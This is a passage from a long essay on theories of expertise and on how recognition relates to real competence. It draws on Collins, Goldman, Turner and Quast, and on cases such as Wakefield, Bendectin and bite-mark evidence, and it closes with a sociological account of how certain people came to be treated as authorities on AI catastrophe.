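The second test does not settle this disagreement. Physicists from other fields knew less than Collins about what specialists would say, but a referee also has to find mistakes in calculations and data. Such physicists bring what Collins and Evans call *referred expertise*, experience of contributing to one field that helps a person understand work in another. Collins and Evans think managers of large scientific projects need it, so they do not regard fluent talk as enough for every job.

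### Goldman's definition

Goldman had earlier distinguished reputational experts from objective ones. *Expertise* (Goldman 2016, in print 2018) gives a fuller account of what objective experts have. Goldman begins by rejecting the reputational view, which he illustrates with a remark by the philosopher Matt Stichter. Stichter writes that if someone loudly claims to be an expert, others can always reply, "Only if we say you are".

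Goldman argues that reputation is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise. An expert may have just arrived in a town where nobody has heard of them, and a person can get a reputation illegitimately, without the ability it implies.

Goldman defines expertise by capacity. A person is an expert in a field if and only if they can help others, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems or carry out a range of tasks in the field that those others could not manage on their own. The expert can give this help by passing on distinctive knowledge or skill.

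This definition is social in one respect, because it mentions the people an expert could help, but it requires only the capacity to help them. A doctor alone on an island, who was hard to place in Carr's account, is an expert under Goldman's definition because they could treat a patient if one arrived.

The wording fits some experts better than others. A surgeon helps a patient by operating, without passing on any skill, and a brilliant mathematician may be unable to explain anything to a beginner. Goldman accepts that teaching is arguably a separate skill, and that people are usually called experts because they can do the difficult task itself.

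He then asks what in an expert's mind makes this help possible. For fields in which people mainly want information, his simplest answer is that an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the field than most people do. But an astronomer who has just discovered a planet may know three facts about it when everyone else knows none, and three facts are hardly enough to make someone an expert on it. So Goldman adds that an expert must have a substantial number of true beliefs about the field. He leaves the number vague because the word "expert" is vague.

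Judging expertise by comparison with other people also causes difficulties. Goldman thinks the best physician of the eighth century plausibly counts as a medical expert for that period, despite having far more false beliefs than an average doctor today. The medical faculty of Paris in 1348 might qualify too, since its members presumably knew more about the body than most people at the time. But they could not help anyone cure or prevent the plague, so on Goldman's capacity definition they were not experts on it.

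Critics may object that nobody can apply a test of truth until long afterwards, perhaps centuries after the expert's death. Goldman agrees that this will often happen, but replies that a fact can be hard to discover and still be a fact. He also considers defining an expert as someone who has more or better evidence than most people and forms beliefs that fit it. This definition would be easier to apply, but people may disagree about what counts as good evidence, and each side could then have its own experts.

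Another objection is that people sometimes call members of an elite "experts" without believing the elite is right. Goldman replies that such speakers are temporarily adopting other people's point of view, as someone might refer to a village's "witch" without believing in witchcraft.

He gives a similar reply to the followers of Foucault and Habermas, who argue that what experts present as neutral fact is really ideology. If those supposed facts are false, he says, the people who asserted them were not experts. This reply protects the idea of expertise, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide now whether a particular adviser is a real expert.

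### Whether an expert has to be right

Collins disagrees with Goldman about whether expertise requires true beliefs. Collins defines an expert as someone whom an expert community has socialised, whether or not the community's beliefs are true, because experts constantly disagree. If experts had to be right, a sociologist studying a dispute between two physicists would have to decide which of them was the expert before starting work, while the physicists themselves were still arguing about who was right. On Collins's definition, both are experts even though one of them is wrong.

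Collins accepts that it follows that there are expert astrologers. He adds that alchemists were experts in alchemy, and that this remains true even though people stopped believing in it. But he excludes abilities such as wearing brown shoes, because anyone can do these things without being socialised into a group, so nobody could fail an imitation game about them.

This is realism about skill rather than truth. An astrologer who has trained for years can do things a beginner can't, such as drawing up a chart that other astrologers will accept, and no outsider's opinion changes that. But the group sets the standard for doing it well, just as group members judge the imitation game. Competence in Collins's sense therefore depends on a community that shares a way of talking and working, but not on recognition by the public or the state.

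Collins and Evans distinguish between choosing which fields are relevant and choosing who is an expert within them. Their theory is about the second choice, and they admit to having "almost nothing to say" about the first. They need to address the first as well if their theory is to help governments, because a minister wants to know whether to consult astrologers at all.

Collins and Evans limit themselves largely to the first of Turner's five kinds of expertise, the kind that nearly everyone in a society accepts, together with knowledge that connects with it, such as the sheep farmers'. They defend this as a preference for "the kind of society we like", in which people with experience of a scientific specialism judge what is true within it. So they treat expertise within a field as real whether or not it is recognised, but their choice of fields rests partly on what their society already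 accepts.

### When specialties disagree

The sociologist Michael Lynch reviewed *Rethinking Expertise* for American Scientist (2008). He thought the theory made sense when one specialty was clearly the relevant one, but that it "does not apply so well" when several are in contention. Several specialties are in contention over AI catastrophe.

Lynch's example is Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Thousands of American families sued its manufacturer, claiming that the drug had caused birth defects. Judges had to decide whether to admit evidence from epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and new analyses that pooled earlier epidemiological studies. Each specialty had real experts who could have passed an imitation game in their own field. A judge who knew this would still not have known how much weight to give a study of rats against a study of pregnant women.

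Collins and Evans can reply that their main example also involved more than one specialty, but the farmers and the scientists in it mostly knew different things, so a sensible official could have used what both groups knew. In the Bendectin cases, the specialties supported different answers to the same question. Interactional expertise would help the chemists and epidemiologists understand each other, but they might still disagree. Collins and Evans acknowledge that they have not yet worked out how to weigh different kinds of expertise against one another.

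Goldman's approach works better here, but it takes time. The manufacturer withdrew Bendectin in 1983, and the rate of birth defects did not fall afterwards. That supported the epidemiologists who had found no link, but it could not help a judge who had to rule before the figures existed.

Lynch also asks in his review who counts as contributing to a field. Scientists named as authors on a paper do, but he asks whether the technicians who calibrate the instruments and the critics who force changes to the paper's claims do too. Laboratories and universities argue about this constantly, because credit and promotion depend on it. Collins and Evans could say that a technician has contributory expertise in running the instrument, even if the paper doesn't list them as an author. Lynch objects that Collins and Evans discuss such cases too little, and treat expertise mainly as an ability individuals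 acquire by joining a group.

### Taking sides

Eyal's objection that anyone who defines expertise takes a side applies to Cumbria. The ministry and the farmers disagreed about whose knowledge counted, so sociologists who call the farmers experts take the farmers' side.

Collins and Evans anticipate this objection and accept much of it. They expect their ideas to enter the argument as "another ripple" in the stream, and expect other people to use them in later disputes about who is an expert. They don't think this is a reason to keep quiet. Politicians have to choose advisers before a scientific dispute is over, and will do so with or without help from people who have studied how knowledge works.

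They also point out that a neutral sociologist, who treats every claim to expertise as a move in a contest, could not say that the tobacco industry had misrepresented the research on smoking. The sociologist could say only that the industry had its own point of view and that its opponents had a political quarrel with it.

Taking a side does not make a judgement wrong. Collins and Evans can support their view of the farmers with evidence from the fenced sheep, which a reader who distrusts sociologists can check. Eyal's objection is stronger against their choice of fields. Because they chose not to define expertise by success, they can't exclude astrologers by pointing to failed predictions, as Goldman can. They can only appeal to a preference for a scientific society, which an astrologer may not share.

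## Can these views tell a real expert from a merely recognised one?

Realists think that a whole community can be wrong about who its experts are. Stichter's reply to anyone who loudly claims to be an expert, "Only if we say you are", seems to leave no room for such a mistake. The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. To be an expert is to have a certain standing with other people, who ask for your opinion and act on it.
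2. People have this standing only if others give it to them.
3. So nobody is an expert unless others say so.

This gets as far as the middle claim, that the role of expert exists only in relation to an audience. The strong claim needs another premise:

4. Nothing apart from this standing makes anyone an expert.
5. So the others cannot be wrong about who is an expert.

Goldman rejects the first step, because he thinks an expert is someone with the capacity to help, whether or not anybody asks. Stichter accepts the first three steps but not the fourth. His remark is about being credited as an expert, which brings power, and he wants people to remember that they can withhold that credit. He also thinks a castaway who fished alone for ten years could become a real expert at fishing. So he and Goldman agree about the castaway's skill, and differ mainly over whether the word "expert" should name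 the skill or the status. The fourth step matters most, and some awkward cases cast doubt on it.

### A fraud nobody has noticed

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in The Lancet on twelve children, suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. He worked at a London teaching hospital and had published in good journals. Vaccination in England fell from about 92% of young children in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. He was later found to have misrepresented the children's histories, and in 2010 The Lancet retracted the paper and he lost his licence. In *Expertise Explained*, Miranda Vilchis (2025) uses the case to argue that recognition is not enough to make someone an expert, since Wakefield's peers accepted him for a time even though he was never an expert on vaccines and autism.

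If the fraud had stayed hidden, the strong claim implies that Wakefield would have remained an expert on the subject for life. It also implies that exposure turned him from an expert into a non-expert, whereas most people would say it showed he had never been one.

Turner can say that Wakefield had cognitive authority with many parents, and that the fall in vaccination was one of its effects. Carr could study how he came across as an expert at the press conference where he presented the paper. Both replies defend the weak and middle claims well, because they explain how a fraud gets the role of expert without implying that he is competent. Eyal has the easiest reply, which is that nothing in Wakefield's network enabled anyone to predict or prevent autism, so there was no expertise for an audience to recognise.

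### Someone who is right and ignored

Miranda Vilchis also argues that recognition isn't necessary. His example is Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist who proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea, and he died in 1930, decades before the magnetism of ancient rocks helped prove him right.

Wegener is a less clear example than he seems, because he was right that continents move but wrong about what moves them. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that a tidal force strong enough to move continents would have stopped the Earth's rotation within a year. Wegener also thought that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the true figure is a couple of centimetres. Being right about one very large question doesn't make someone good at answering a field's questions, and some of his critics were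 competent too. The Cumbrian farmers are a better example, because they knew a great deal about sheep and hill grazing, and the bentonite trial failed for the reason they had given.

A defender of the middle claim can accept all this. Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust*, hold that people can fill the social role of expert only if somebody thinks they have knowledge that others need. Turner could say the same of the farmers, who had knowledge but no audience in the ministry. Carr would add that the ministry's scientists had forms and measurements for caesium but none for what a hill farmer notices. Eyal's approach suggests that geologists overlooked less in Wegener's case than the legend implies, because in 1912 nobody had the instruments and ocean surveys needed to show how continents move.

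The strong claim has no good answer, because it implies that the farmers in Cumbria had no expertise for officials to overlook until those officials recognised them.

### Two audiences with opposite experts

Many people trust scholars who believe that God created the Earth a few thousand years ago, and many others trust geologists and biologists. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, asks whether both groups of scholars would then have authority, even though they contradict each other. Miranda Vilchis thinks that a purely social view of expertise leads to a contradiction here, because the same person would be both an expert and not an expert.

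It need not. He himself describes a Chinese student whose handwriting is expert by European standards and ordinary in Beijing, and he sees no contradiction because each judgement compares the student with different people. The same goes for a creationist, as it did for Turner's theologians, so the middle claim still holds.

But an oil company deciding where to drill has to choose between creationists and geologists, and it hires geologists who date rocks in millions of years because those dates help it find oil. Eyal can explain this easily, since finding oil is a task and one network is better at it. Carr can too, because a dry well exposes a bad performer just as a leaking pipe does. On the strong claim, the company has only joined one of the audiences, and a run of dry wells would not be evidence that it had joined the wrong one.

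Miranda Vilchis also argues that the social view defeats itself. If experts are whoever people say they are, people who reject the view can declare that its defenders aren't experts on expertise, and nobody need listen to them. This argument fails because the strong claim is about who counts as an expert, not about which statements are true. It could be true even if all its defenders were cranks.

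### Who certifies the certifiers

Audiences often rely on what Turner calls second-order experts to judge who is an expert. *Expertise and Cognition*, a post on the philosophy blog Brains, points out that this only moves the question back a step, because somebody has to know that the second-order experts are experts.

American dentists who match bite marks to suspects' teeth show how serious this can be. They have had their own certifying board since the 1970s, and courts have accepted its members as expert witnesses. In 2015 two dentists showed about 40 certified examiners photographs of 100 injuries and first asked them whether there was enough evidence to say if each injury was a human bite. The examiners all agreed on only four of the 100.

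Turner's answer to the regress is that the chain of certifiers ends with an audience that accepts one of them. This is historically correct, and it supports the weak claim, because the board's members got to testify once judges accepted the board. Carr's idea of naturalisation explains why the trouble stayed hidden, since a certificate doesn't show the examiners' disagreements. But only something like Eyal's appeal to the task gives an outsider a reason to stop at any particular point in the chain. The photographs did not need certifying, because when trained people give conflicting answers to the same question, some of them must be wrong, and a reader can see this without knowing any dentistry.

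The regress, then, makes it hard for a realist to find out who is competent, but it is a worse problem for the strong claim. If only experts can make someone an expert, nobody could have been the first. If any audience can do it, a group of admirers could make someone an expert surgeon even if that person cannot operate.

### Whether sociologists can say that experts failed

Many sociologists of science have a professional reason to avoid calling experts wrong. In the 1970s David Bloor of Edinburgh University proposed the *symmetry principle*, that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Older historians blamed prejudice for the belief that bad air causes disease, but saw no need to explain the belief in germs, because germs do cause disease. Bloor's followers explain both beliefs by looking at the training, experiments, rivalries and interests of the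 people who held them. The truth of the germ theory can't by itself explain why doctors came to believe it, since it was just as true in 1700, when hardly anyone did.

Turner (2010), in *Normal Accidents of Expertise*, argues that sociologists can say that experts failed without giving up symmetry. Symmetry requires them to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes, but whether a belief is true is a separate question. Similarly, physiologists explain healthy and diseased hearts by the same laws and can still tell which patient is ill.

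Turner takes his model of failure from Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in chemical and nuclear plants. Perrow called a system tightly coupled if trouble in one part quickly affects the others. Small faults can then combine in unforeseen ways, and Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because the ordinary working of the plant produces them. Turner's first example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Nine days after it started up in September 2008, a connection between two magnets failed, and an electric arc burned through the enclosure that held the liquid helium. The safety valves opened, but their designers had not planned for so much gas, and the pressure tore magnets from their supports. Turner traces the bad connection partly to a sensible decision to use lead-free solder, which protected the workers.

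His second example concerns knowledge itself. From 1970 the chemist Raymond Davis counted neutrinos, tiny particles from the Sun, using a vat of dry-cleaning fluid at the bottom of a South Dakota gold mine. He found about a third of the number that theory predicted. Other scientists suspected errors in his chemistry, his calculations or the accepted model of the Sun, and most then lost interest. Around 2001 physicists established that neutrinos come in three types and change from one to another on the way to Earth, and Davis's fluid could detect only one type. Davis's experiment had been sound, and physicists had been wrong for decades to think that neutrinos have no mass and cannot change type.

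Physicists are Turner's best example of generally acknowledged experts, so he clearly believes that even recognised experts can be wrong. He also explains their mistakes and their successes by the same causes. Scientists set aside Davis's result because it was a lone anomaly that conflicted with a well-supported theory, and setting aside such results usually protects them from error.

In both cases, though, everyone involved agreed that something had gone wrong. Turner shows that a sociologist can report a failure that the experts admit, but this is less useful to a minister who has to choose an adviser beforehand. He does less well with a disputed case. He writes that climate scientists had failed to anticipate a slowdown in warming, and that emails taken from the University of East Anglia in 2009 showed researchers suppressing facts and manipulating peer review. Watson thinks the same emails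 show normal scientific behaviour that the public misunderstood. British inquiries in 2010 found no dishonesty, although one criticised the researchers for a lack of openness, and the years from 2015 to 2024 were the ten warmest on record. That evidence favours Watson on the main point. People who follow the symmetry principle can still use such evidence, but the principle doesn't help them find it.

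### Experts as people who perform a service

Some philosophers try to combine competence and recognition in one definition of expertise. Quast (2018) argues in *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise* that neither is enough alone.

He uses an imagined case to argue that recognition alone doesn't make someone an expert. Kobe is a celebrated translator from Swahili who secretly sends all his work to freelancers. Kobe always delivers excellent translations, but few people would call him an expert translator. Eyal could add that the expertise is real and belongs to the network, while Kobe takes the credit for it.

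Quast argues that competence alone isn't enough to make someone an expert. Suppose someone inherits a wine cellar and asks an expert to value it. The expert offers far less than the heir expected and can't or won't explain the price, although it is exactly right. Quast thinks the heir may now stop treating this person as an expert, even though the expert's palate is as good as ever. Clients need to be able to trust the people who serve them, so experts must also be able and willing to explain their work.

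He concludes that people are experts only if they are suited to perform a particular service for a particular client and have done nothing to forfeit that standing. Whether they are suited depends on how they compare with the client, so a fluent German speaker is an expert in German on holiday in France but not at home. This is a version of the middle claim with an added competence requirement, which excludes both Kobe and Wakefield.

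Croce (2019), in *Objective Expertise and Functionalist Constraints*, objects that Quast's definition lets in too many people. Quast counts his father-in-law, a keen amateur, as an expert because he can mend the family's kitchen drain, but a plumbing engineer is an expert too. Croce says that counting both as experts requires inventing a tiny field, such as mending drains at the Quasts' house. With fields that narrow, Croce's aunt Renata, who helps people in an Italian village "like" posts on Facebook, would be an objective expert in doing so.

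He also objects that the definition excludes people it should include. He imagines a physicist, nicknamed Ivory Tower, who develops cameras that can see round corners and refuses to discuss the work with anyone not involved in it. Rescue teams may one day depend on those cameras, and it seems odd to deny that the physicist is an expert in optics. The same goes for a bridge engineer who is very bad at explaining things to the public.

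This second objection is the stronger one. The wine expert's silence gives the heir a good reason not to rely on the valuation, but only because the heir can't tell whether the price is fair. The heir would be in the same position if the expert were a cheat. Quast treats a condition for being trusted as a condition for being an expert. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, instead defines experts by their ability to contribute to the progress of their discipline. That definition fits the physicist but excludes a good family doctor who has never done research.

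Quast later proposed that whether it is true to call someone an expert depends on the context in which the speaker uses the word and on the standards of whoever assesses the statement. Steve Fuller makes a more general complaint in *Expertise as a form of knowledge*. He calls this proposal an example of how easily people can lose sight of what they wanted to explain, and wonders what readers would make of the formula if nobody told them it was about expertise. His criticism doesn't show that the formula is false, but the formula would be little help to someone choosing between two pension advisers.

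Grundmann concedes less to realism. He contrasts his relational view with any theory on which someone can be an expert without clients. He also points out that Collins, in a 1985 book, found no independent standard for judging researchers at the frontier of knowledge and concluded that social processes decided who counted as competent. Collins later held that a sociologist can evaluate expertise, which Grundmann calls a radical shift that Collins does not mention prominently. Collins could answer that he now judges who has the relevant experience, not whose claims are correct. In any case, his change of mind doesn't show which position was mistaken.

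Grundmann holds that clients are the main judges of experts. He also observes that private citizens usually want the best advice, whereas organisations have often already made their decision and want an expert to legitimise it. This is a problem for his account, because a ministry that hires an economist to defend a tax cut may be delighted with the service whether or not the economics is any good. The relational view describes the expert's role well, but it needs a separate notion of competence to distinguish good advice from welcome advice.

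### Whether the public has to agree

In September 2021 the committee that advises the British government on vaccination declined to recommend Covid-19 vaccines for all healthy children aged 12 to 15. It thought the medical benefit was too small, given uncertainty about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The CDC in the United States was recommending the vaccines for that age group. A few days later the British government decided to offer them anyway, partly to prevent further disruption to schools. A parent could find highly qualified people on both sides.

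Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, conclude that on matters affecting the public, nobody can be an expert without being trusted as one. They reason that non-experts have to credit experts on trust, because anyone who could check whether an expert's beliefs are true would hardly need the expert. On this account, expertise is whatever set of features warrants that trust, and knowing the truth usually helps but isn't required. They argue that experts should earn trust by admitting uncertainty, disagreement and how their values affect their advice.

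In one of their examples of what can happen otherwise, some countries introduced a dengue vaccine between 2015 and 2017, although at least one group of experts had warned of risks. The vaccine turned out to make severe dengue more likely in children who had never had the disease before vaccination. In the Philippines, where more than 800,000 children had received it, confidence in other vaccines fell sharply too.

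Watson replies that this confuses how people find experts with what makes someone worth believing. If expertise required public trust, he says, the public could never lose trust in its experts, because they would stop being experts as soon as they lost that trust. He adds that even if the CDC had been a model of humility and openness and the British committee the reverse, that would not have settled whether the vaccine was safe for a 13-year-old. While the specialists disagreed, he argues, the public's best course was to suspend judgement.

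Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "authority". Giubilini and colleagues define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts to be reliable, so an untrusted expert lacks it by definition. Watson means a claim on what people ought to believe, which Cassandra had although no one listened. His sense is the one that matters to a parent deciding about a vaccine. The word "warrants" also supports most of his position, because people can fail to trust someone whose qualities warrant trust. Only the middle claim of the original argument holds up, and only for advisers who address the public.

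Watson is less convincing when he argues that openness may not produce trust. The East Anglia emails did great damage, but someone took them without permission, so they are weak evidence of what happens when scientists volunteer their doubts. He also cites Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the Atlantic in 1995. Environmental campaigners forced the company to dismantle it on land instead, and Watson says all parties later accepted that sinking it would have been better for the environment. Greenpeace apologised for badly overestimating how much oil was on board, but it still opposed dumping such structures at sea on principle, and marine engineers have no special authority over that. The case supports Giubilini and colleagues' claim that experts should say which part of their advice is science and which is a value judgement.

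### How recognition can be evidence

Recognition can be a good sign of competence even though an audience confers it. Suppose 1,000 people say they can do a certain job and 200 of them really can. Two audiences assess them. The first recognises 80% of the competent people and 10% of the rest, and the second recognises 50% and 40% respectively.

| | Discerning audience | Undiscerning audience |
|---|---|---|
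| Competent people recognised | 160 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Other people recognised | 80 of 800 | 320 of 800 |
| Total recognised | 240 | 420 |
| Chance that a recognised person is competent | 160 ÷ 240 = 0.67 | 100 ÷ 420 = 0.24 |

A client who picks someone recognised by the first audience has a two in three chance of getting someone competent. With the second audience the chance is 24%, hardly better than the 20% from picking a claimant at random. About 17% of the people the second audience turns away are competent, compared with 5% of those the first turns away.

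The calculation treats competence and recognition as two separate facts about each person. If the strong claim were true, they would be the same fact, so every recognised person would be competent whichever audience had chosen them, and the two columns would not differ. The weak and middle claims don't imply this. Turner and Carr can study how each audience chooses experts, and a realist can use their findings to estimate the percentages.

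If only 2% of the claimants are competent, someone the discerning audience approves has only a 14% chance of being competent, because the incompetent claimants are so numerous that they make up most of those approved. Recognition is therefore weak evidence in any field where real competence is rare. A second judge's approval can help a great deal, but only if that judge works independently. With an independent second judge as discerning as the first, the original 67% rises to 94% for a person whom both approve, but it stays at 67% if the second judge simply copies the first.

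### What makes an audience discerning

Feedback probably matters most. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain finds out tomorrow whether they were right, and so does everyone who heard the forecast. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and they can learn from the results. When feedback is poor, fewer people become competent, and audiences find it harder to identify those who do.

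A track record shows people who weren't there how someone's past judgments turned out, but it has to be complete. An economist famous for predicting one crash may also have predicted six that never happened.

An open test can help a person whom nobody yet recognises. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree. Many of the experts who judged the entries favoured astronomical methods. John Harrison, a clockmaker with little formal education, instead built a watch that easily met the standard on a voyage to Barbados in 1764. The judges still raised objections, and he received the last large payment only after Parliament intervened in 1773. They could still refuse to recognise him after he passed the test, but their refusal was much harder to defend.

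Often a novice has no such test and two experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that can help:

1. The arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other.
2. How many other experts agree with each.
3. The judgement of people who assess experts, including those who award degrees and professional qualifications.
4. Signs of interests or biases that might affect what an expert says.
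5. Each expert's past record.

Giubilini and colleagues doubt that any of these would have helped parents in 2021. Most parents couldn't follow the statistics, both sides had excellent credentials and similar records, each had plenty of supporters, and career pressures could have influenced either. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) similarly argues that in hard cases, novices who try to apply such criteria won't reliably end up with better-justified beliefs. This is a fair objection to using the list to choose between two distinguished committees, but a much weaker one to using it on Wakefield, whose claims other researchers tested and could not confirm, and who had taken money from lawyers preparing to sue the vaccine's manufacturers.

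### From Frye to Daubert

American judges face the novice's problem whenever a party calls an expert witness, and they have tried two ways to handle it. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington heard the appeal of James Frye, who had been convicted of murder. The trial judge had refused to hear an expert who had given Frye an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The appeals court upheld the refusal, ruling that courts should admit evidence from a scientific method only after the method has won "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

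The *Frye* standard relies on the second kind of evidence in Goldman's list, agreement among other experts. It lets judges avoid deciding scientific questions, but they still have to decide which field's experts to ask. Physiologists might reject a lie detector that professional lie-detector examiners all accept. If a judge consults only the people who make a living from a technique, general acceptance is almost guaranteed.

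In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced this standard in the federal courts. The case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, was one of the Bendectin lawsuits that Lynch used against Collins and Evans. Under *Daubert*, judges must decide whether an expert's method is reliable, not just whether the expert's field accepts it. The Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether there are standards for using it. Judges can still consider general acceptance, but only as one factor among several.

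This is a better question, but the judges who have to answer it are still novices. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who agreed with dropping *Frye*, worried that judges would have to become amateur scientists. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges a few years later, and only about one in twenty showed that they clearly understood what it means for a theory to be testable or for a method to have an error rate. It is also unclear whether the change made much practical difference. The families in *Daubert* lost again in 1995 under the new standard. Some states still use *Frye*, and when Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon compared how often defendants tried to move lawsuits from state to federal court, they found no sign that the choice of standard mattered.

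Bite-mark comparison is the clearest failure. In 2016 a council of scientists advising President Obama looked for studies that tested examiners on samples whose true source was known. It found good evidence for DNA analysis of a sample from one person, but concluded that bite-mark comparison fell far short of that standard. By then, American courts had been admitting bite-mark testimony for about forty years, under both *Frye* and *Daubert*.

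## How some people came to be treated as authorities on AI catastrophe

Newspapers, ministers and parliaments came to accept certain people as authorities on AI catastrophe without anything like the hearings that courts hold before accepting an expert. Researchers who have studied how this happened have mostly looked at the famous people who warned the public from 2014 onwards and at a small community that had been discussing the danger since the early 2000s.

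### Warnings from famous people

On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in The Independent that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. Their article was prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about such a machine. Later that year the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". Newspapers reported these warnings eagerly, partly because their readers already knew the names.

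In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) compiled a chronology of such statements in the press between 2014 and 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", meaning people whose expertise in their own fields is undisputed but whose knowledge of AI is questionable. Galanos found that experts on AI itself were largely absent from the debate, and recommended that governments bring more of them into policymaking.

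The chronology is good evidence for the weak claim about recognition, because it shows particular warnings appearing in the press and then in official documents. It is weaker evidence of how officials judged those warnings. In 2016 a draft report to the European Parliament warned that AI might threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation. A White House report that year also mentioned the warnings, but concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

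Russell also fits Galanos's idea of expanding experts poorly, since he had co-written the standard textbook on AI. The idea fits the years after 2018 even less well, because by then some of the most prominent people giving warnings had helped invent the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos explains why the public came to see Hinton as an authority on AI in general. AI researchers had long belonged to two rival camps. One wrote explicit rules and symbols, and the other, which included Hinton, trained neural networks. The neural network camp used to avoid the name "AI", which it associated with inflated expectations, but took it up again once its methods succeeded. People now treat neural networks and AI as much the same thing, so Hinton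 can speak for the whole field, which Abbott would call a gain in jurisdiction.

Galanos adds that the first camp has often criticised talk of existential risk, because its members remember how earlier hype led to funding cuts. But the old rivalry doesn't predict very well who is worried. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, but he thinks the fear is absurd.

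### A community that trains its own members

The famous outsiders repeated arguments that others had invented. Many came from what *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calls an epistemic community, whose members share both values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines four of the community's activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

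Their article opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student takes a job at a company that builds language models and, in their spare time, reads research papers that forum members post about making the models safer. Collins and Evans would recognise this as socialisation. By the end, the student can talk as other members do and has a job that lets them influence AI directly.

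The forums also rank their members. *From paperclips to bombs*, a newer study of how the community's ideas about risk have changed, describes the forum LessWrong as its main hub for over a decade. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never went to university, founded it. Readers vote on posts, and votes from members with high scores count for more. Members therefore act as second-order experts in Turner's sense, a position they got through other members' votes.

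Forecasting and prize competitions can also make people authorities. People listen to a forecaster with a good record on elections or technology about when AI might surpass people, although that record comes from questions that were settled sooner. The results of prize competitions depend on who chooses the judges. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of the probability of AI disaster.

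Ahmed and colleagues show how newcomers enter this community and its members spread into companies, universities and policy organisations. But they deliberately leave out neighbouring groups, such as AI ethics researchers who focus on present harms, so they cannot say whether this community is unusually closed. Many scientific specialties, including climate science, also train their own members, judge one another's work and share strong convictions, so these traits don't show whether a field's claims are true.

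### From LessWrong to the House of Lords

In Turner's terms, Yudkowsky and the other early members of this community were sectarian experts, meaning that members accepted their authority, whether or not their claims were right. Most academics ignored them or, as the machine-learning researcher David Krueger recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, thought the subject was on the fringe.

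The community and the famous outsiders could help each other. Hawking had done no research on AI but could reach almost anyone, including the many people who had not heard Bostrom and Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. Tegmark connected the two groups by co-founding the Future of Life Institute in 2014, with Musk as an adviser.

Officials became a large part of the audience for warnings about AI catastrophe in 2023. That spring the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) recounts that Ursula von der Leyen,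 the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament in September. A year later the Commission appointed Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI.

Governments also hired people directly. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the new American and British institutes, which test AI models and advise officials, recruited Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. Both were well-regarded AI safety researchers who had worked at OpenAI. But officials did not always agree with the AI safety community's proposals. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill that would have required companies to test for catastrophic risks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

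In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, two peers treated AI developers and executives as authorities on the technology's dangers (official record, reprinted by Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Goldsmith, who said he did not pretend to be an expert, said that many of the people who built the technology, including winners of Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards, were warning of extinction. Baroness Cass, a paediatrician, said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". Her reasoning is sensible up to a point, because people rarely exaggerate the dangers of what they sell. But the executives' worry is better evidence of their sincerity than of their ability to foresee a disaster.

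The peers had help drawing up their list of authorities. Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech. Three weeks later Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence and, according to Parallel Parliament, also thanked ControlAI.

The claimants now belong to several of Turner's types. Hinton and Bengio are generally acknowledged experts on neural networks, and many people trust their opinions about extinction for that reason, just as people once trusted Oppenheimer on the hydrogen bomb because of his work on the atomic bomb. Christiano and Irving became officials' experts when they joined the institutes. Yudkowsky kept his sect and gained a personal following in 2025, when he and Nate Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers at AI companies look like subsidised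 experts, except that it is unclear whether their employers gain from the warnings, which may bring regulation but also advertise the product's power.

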